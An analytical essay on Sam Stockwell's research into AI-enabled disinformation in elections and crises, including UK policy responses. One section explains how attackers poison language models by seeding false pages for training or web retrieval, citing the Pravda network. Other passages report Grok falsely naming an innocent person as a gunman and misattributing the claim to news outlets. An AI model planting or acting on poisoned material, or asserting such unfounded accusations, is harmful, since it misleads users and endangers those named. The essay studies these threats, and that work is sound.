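Ofcom's advisers were more sceptical. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which the Online Safety Act required Ofcom to set up, suggested that overreaction might be a greater threat than disinformation and misinformation. It compared asking what Ofcom was doing about online misinformation to asking what it was doing about people's mistakes on the internet. This is a serious objection to the general code of conduct on disinformation that CETaS wanted from Ofcom. The objection is weaker against action on specific harms such as harassment, where Stockwell's evidence is also stronger.

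The main chance to change the law was the Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16 and tighten the rules on political donations. At a hearing in March 2026, a witness from Demos asked for the Electoral Commission to have powers to investigate platform data (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Much like Stockwell, the witness cited a lack of evidence about the scale of the problem, but the proposal would give access to a regulator rather than researchers. Full Fact told MPs that amendments on media literacy and online safety had failed because they fell outside the bill's scope. Kambo (2026) reported in *Loose ends* that the bill was still before the Lords in late November, when the Electoral Commission wanted peers to strengthen it. The committee that had questioned Stockwell in May had not yet published its findings.

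*Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a Lords debate in which the government rejected a ban on such deepfakes because it saw no "reliable" way to tell what was real. CETaS had not asked for a general ban either. The government's reason is a good argument against relying on automatic detection, but it is weaker when the person shown can deny the event. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Freeman knew it was false and reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime. The Ministry of Justice review that Stockwell had proposed nine months earlier could have considered such cases, although a change to electoral law alone might not have helped Freeman, who was not fighting an election at the time.

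## From elections to chatbots, scams and crises, 2025 to 2026

Stockwell kept writing about elections in 2025 but focused less on fake videos of politicians. The expert analysis *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, which the Turing's repository dates to 17 November 2025, builds on data from the three 2024 studies. Stockwell identifies three misuses of AI in the 2025 elections: financial scams, attempts to change results by lowering turnout, and disinformation sophisticated enough to be harder to debunk. Some political parties made these problems worse, as did people who planted false material for chatbots to repeat.

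### Scams, turnout and forged news

The scams fit the pattern of 2024, when the clearest harms did not depend on changing anyone's vote. If a fraudster uses a candidate's face to sell a bogus investment, the victims lose their money whoever wins the election. Falsehoods aimed at turnout are closer to what people usually mean by election interference. They may also be easier to use, because frightening someone into staying at home probably takes less effort than persuading them to switch parties.

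A video from Germany's federal election of February 2025 could have discouraged people from going out to vote. Its makers took genuine communications from MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, and added AI-generated narration about bomb threats, poisoned ballots and imminent attacks. BlackScore, which describes the case on its blog, is a vendor with some commercial interest in the threat. The video's existence does not show that anyone stayed at home.

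The real MI6 material also made the video harder to debunk, since a fact-checker had to separate the true parts from the false ones. BlackScore reports fake CNN and France 24 newscasts before Ecuador's election the same month, and adds that the fake Catherine Connolly withdrawal imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. Forgeries like these exploit the usual advice to check a claim against a trusted outlet. One weakness is that the outlet can quickly say whether it ran the story.

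At a round table in the British Embassy in Warsaw, covered in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, Stockwell said there was still no evidence that AI had directly influenced any election result. AI tools had produced only about 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections. If that is a share of items, it does not measure how many people saw them. Stockwell did not want to stop people from publishing AI-generated content, but thought that politicians and candidates should label theirs and that the law should allow harmful deepfakes to be removed quickly.

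### How data poisoning works

Data poisoning means planting false material where an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it. During training, a company feeds a model huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. An attacker can publish the same false claim on many sites, so that the company's software collects the pages and the model learns the claim. Poisoning can also happen after training, because many chatbots search the web when they lack an answer, and a page that an attacker put up the day before can shape the reply. The user sees a fluent answer and may never look at the site behind it.

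BISI's *AI-Driven Information Warfare* points out that an attacker does not have to persuade anyone directly, only to compromise a system that people already trust. It argues that ordinary content moderation cannot deal with this problem, because the contamination is in the training data. That is too pessimistic about web searches, since a company can stop its chatbot from using a site once someone has identified it. The argument is more convincing for claims a model has already learned. Contaminated answers can also end up in the training data of later models.

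The best-known example is Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites. According to the training company AI CERTs, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that the network had published millions of low-quality articles to influence language models, and that chatbots repeated its claims about a third of the time. That rate presumably comes from questions chosen to test those claims, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them.

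NewsGuard's finding is general, but the Irish presidential election of 2025 illustrates the danger. A voter unsure about the fake withdrawal might have asked a chatbot whether Connolly was still standing. If copies of the false story had outnumbered the denials online, the chatbot could have repeated it. This scenario is hypothetical, and it would be much harder to bring about in a country where established news organisations quickly publish corrections.

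### The crisis study

Stockwell's next large project dealt with breaking news, when chatbots depend most on fresh web pages. CETaS published *Adding Fuel to the Fire* on 11 February 2026. Stockwell wrote it with Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald, a researcher at Oxford and the Turing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*.

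The project had a grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stockwell (2025) mentioned the grant and some early findings in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the board that reviews Meta's content decisions. Stockwell signed it as a Research Associate in November 2025 and had been promoted to Senior Research Associate by the time the report came out three months later. Intersec printed the newer title in May 2026, the latest dated record of the post.

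Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and ran a simulation of an AI-driven security incident. The team identified at least 15 major international crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI information threats had played a role. An AI information threat is false or harmful information that AI tools create, spread or repeat. The earliest case Horton names is the Southport murders, and the latest is the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia.

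This selection rule is loose. Every event was included because it involved an AI threat, so the list shows that such threats occur in many kinds of crisis but not how often. To measure that, the team would also have to count the major crises without them. "Played a role" could mean anything from one misleading image to a campaign that set off violence, and Poland Insight strengthened the phrase to "a significant role".

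The starting date is also somewhat arbitrary. Stockwell later wrote that Southport was "just the beginning", but Poland Insight describes a viral 2023 deepfake of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London. It falsely suggested that he was criticising Remembrance Day commemorations and supporting pro-Palestinian marches planned for the same period.

### Southport and the three stages

In July 2024 the murder of three young girls in Southport, a town in north-west England, led to days of riots across the country. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) uses the case to trace AI's role in online content, from creation to consumption. (Stockwell misdates the murders to September in his submission to Meta's board.)

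In the first stage, people made AI-generated songs that called on UK citizens to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. They also made images of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. Some of this material appeared within 24 hours of the murders. Stockwell is a little more cautious in the submission, writing that several pieces "showed indicators of AI generation".

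At the second stage, the website Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. Someone had set up the site through a service that advertises AI-generated content to people who want a passive income. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* quotes the CETaS report's conclusion that AI-generated misinformation "played a role in injecting divisive falsehoods" into the debate after the murders. The service's advertising suggests that AI was involved, but it does not prove that AI wrote this article, let alone invented the name, which a person could have copied from a rumour.

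*Riot Starter* has no example from Southport of the third stage, in which users ask chatbots what is happening. Stockwell explains why chatbots are unreliable during live events. A model has no training data about something that happened an hour ago, so it searches the web and may pick up viral posts, including AI-generated ones. It then presents them in a confident, personalised answer when it would be better to decline.

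The clearest example came after the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Grok, the chatbot built into X, falsely claimed that a registered Democrat in Utah had been identified as the gunman, and wrongly attributed this to major news outlets. The person had no connection with the shooting. Grok also called a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a Unite the Kingdom protest fake, and that false claim drew two million views, according to The Independent.

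Stockwell's other examples are varied:

| Crisis | What people made with AI | What bots or chatbots did |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan conflict, May 2025 | A deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat; images of dead bodies presented as proof of India's attack | Grok took old footage of a Sudanese airport for a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase |
| Liverpool victory parade, 2025 | None described | Inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the driver who hit the crowd was an immigrant or asylum seeker |
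| Israel–Iran conflict, June 2025 | Images of destroyed Israeli fighter jets; a video of a precise strike on Iran's Evin prison | Grok said AI-generated videos of missile strikes were genuine |
| Charlie Kirk shooting, September 2025 | "High-quality" versions of blurry FBI photographs that changed the suspect's face and shirt | Grok named the wrong person |
| Bondi Beach attack, December 2025 | A deepfake of a survivor "staging" his injuries, seen more than 10 million times | Grok judged a deepfake image of the attack authentic |

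Governments shared fakes, as did anonymous users. Iran's supreme leader posted an AI-generated picture of missile strikes that received more than six million views. Israel's foreign minister posted the Evin video, which seemed to show a blast opening only the prison gates, although the real attack killed civilians. Other fakes involved countries that were not fighting. In one, Pakistan's defence minister seemed to say that Pakistan had warned Iran about the Israeli attack.

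The Liverpool case fits the study least well. Stockwell writes that the accounts seemed to be trying to make money from engagement, but inauthentic accounts don't have to use AI, since one person can run dozens of them with ordinary software.

### Did AI cause harm or only accompany it?

Stockwell attributes a larger effect to AI in crises than in elections. *Riot Starter* says AI information threats "contributed to" confusion, conspiracy theories and real-world harm. One reason to treat the two differently is that an election is usually decided by thousands of votes, while a few dozen people can start a riot. A fake with a small audience could therefore matter a great deal in a crisis if the wrong people see it.

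The Southport songs and images did not necessarily have this effect. A parliamentary inquiry found that the lack of facts about the suspect had "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow", and extremist groups used the rumours to organise protests. According to Poland Insight, social media algorithms and posts by influential politicians amplified the claim that the killer was a Muslim immigrant. The war in Gaza had also already led to a record increase in anti-Muslim incidents in the UK, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology. The riots could easily have happened without AI, given a false name, a lack of facts and organised groups ready to exploit both.

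Stockwell's strongest figure on exposure comes from an analysis of the riots, in which users were three times more likely to view xenophobic AI-generated material with violent narratives than non-synthetic content. This comparison does not separate the effect of AI from that of the violence, which may attract viewers whether or not the material is AI-generated. Viewing the material also does not show that someone took part in a riot. Court records and defendants' phones would be better evidence, because they could show what rioters had seen and shared beforehand.

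The submission also describes much of the harm in the wars only as possible. It says the videos of missile strikes "may have" made it harder for civilians to find safe areas, and the fakes about Pakistan and other countries "could have" complicated efforts to prevent escalation if more people had seen them. Stockwell concluded that AI tools had become part of each side's wider propaganda and helped both sides raise morale, but the submission cites no measure of morale.

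The case for causation is much stronger where an AI system introduced the error itself. Grok accused an innocent person, which is clear without estimating what its users would otherwise have believed. The upscaling tools likewise invented the facial details in the altered FBI photographs, because software that enlarges a blurry picture fills in missing detail with guesses. Stockwell warns that such mistakes could lead to people being wrongly targeted or detained, but does not report that this happened to the person Grok named.

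Horton summarises the CETaS report in firmer terms, writing that AI-generated content had in some instances complicated police work and encouraged real-world violence. "Encouraged" fairly describes a song that tells people to hunt others down, but the claim that such encouragement led to an actual attack still needs evidence.

### Helpful uses

Stockwell argues that AI can also help in a crisis. After the Southport riots, researchers used the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool (SMART), which sorts posts with AI, to trace how quickly false information had spread and where in the UK it was concentrated. In Warsaw, Stockwell said this made it possible to target counter-narratives at particular places. That would be useful to the police and councils, but neither account reports that anyone did it in time to prevent violence. Stockwell also said AI had been quite effective at finding bot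 accounts, including around the European elections, so that platforms could remove them.

Some services answer users' own questions. The LINE chatbot in Taiwan, which Stockwell later described to MPs, compares a submitted link with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. If it finds no match, users can forward the submission to a person. The chatbot handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic. In India's 2024 elections, a WhatsApp tip line combined detection software with human experts to tell users whether a video or audio clip was AI-generated. Such services are in demand and sensibly designed, but Stockwell acknowledges that researchers still need to find out how well these responses work.

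The best evidence is for DebunkBot, a chatbot that gives people tailored rebuttals to conspiracy theories they believe. Stockwell reports that it reduced belief by 20% among 2,000 participants who each believed at least one such theory, and that some reductions lasted up to two months. Poland Insight's account of the original study, which *Science* published in September 2024, gives the same number of participants and an average reduction of about 20%. This figure measures how much participants' belief weakened, not how many gave up the theory, so someone who began 80% sure and whose belief fell by a fifth would still be 64% sure.

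The result is impressive because people often hold such beliefs stubbornly, but it does not transfer easily to a crisis. DebunkBot relied on facts, and established conspiracy theories have usually been investigated for years. In the first hours after Southport, the public did not have the facts. A chatbot with nothing reliable to cite would be in the same position as Grok, and a persuasive one could make a mistake more convincing. People who agree to discuss their beliefs for a study may also be more open to argument than people who are angry and looking for someone to blame.

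### Proposals to government, Ofcom and AI companies

CETaS researchers want the government to prepare a crisis response strategy specifically for AI. It would set out indicators to monitor, severity thresholds so that officials know when to escalate, and formal arrangements for sharing data with AI companies. The government would also send fact-checking guidance to schools and universities and publish it on social media. Agreeing thresholds in advance makes sense because officials would have little time to argue about them during a crisis. During a later round of the Israel–Iran conflict, McDonald told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that journalists may need hours or days to verify a story, while AI-generated misinformation starts to shape opinion almost at once.

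For chatbots, the authors propose a pop-up warning that answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. This would be inexpensive and easier for companies than making a chatbot refuse to answer. It would also be less effective, because people quickly learn to dismiss pop-ups and the company would have to recognise that an incident had begun. Refusing to answer seems better when the question concerns an accusation against a named person.

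The authors also ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, to create new channels for sharing information about threats. If one company noticed a network planting false stories, others could exclude that network's sites. The benefit would depend on which companies took part, because most of the chatbot errors in Stockwell's examples come from Grok, and a scheme without its developer would leave out much of the problem.

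They asked Ofcom to examine the financial incentives behind AI-enabled disinformation in its consultation on fraudulent advertising, which it had scheduled for summer 2026. The CETaS report cites a count of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight. McDonald says the people behind content farms often care little about the politics of the country they write about and simply profit from the attention that anger attracts.

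Cutting off that income could discourage future sites like Channel3Now without requiring anyone to judge each article, which makes this one of the more promising proposals. But a consultation on fraudulent advertising may be an awkward place for it, because an advert beside a false story can be honest. The fault then lies with the site that earns money from the advert.

### The National Centre for Information Defence

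On 22 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations General Assembly that the UK would create a National Centre for Information Defence. Markovic (2026) reports in *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* that the centre is meant to "detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states, and will work with intelligence agencies, government departments, the police and social media companies. Burnham accused Russia of using bots, fake websites and the forged branding of 28 British organisations, and expected AI to multiply the threat.

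The announcement resembles what CETaS had asked for in February, but Markovic does not link it to Stockwell. Others had asked for something closer to what was announced. The Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a single body to counter state disinformation in July 2025, seven months before the crisis study. A seminar summary from CREST (2026), a British centre for research on security threats, called for a permanent national centre to monitor disinformation and forecast public disorder. Full Fact (2026) complained that responsibility for elections, online safety and crisis communication was scattered across institutions with overlapping or unclear mandates.

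The new centre's remit would also exclude much of what Stockwell describes. It could pursue the Pravda network over the Bondi Beach deepfake, but Channel3Now and the Liverpool accounts seem to have been motivated by money, and Grok could make its errors without a hostile state's involvement. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, welcomed the centre but warned that it would not address domestic misinformation.
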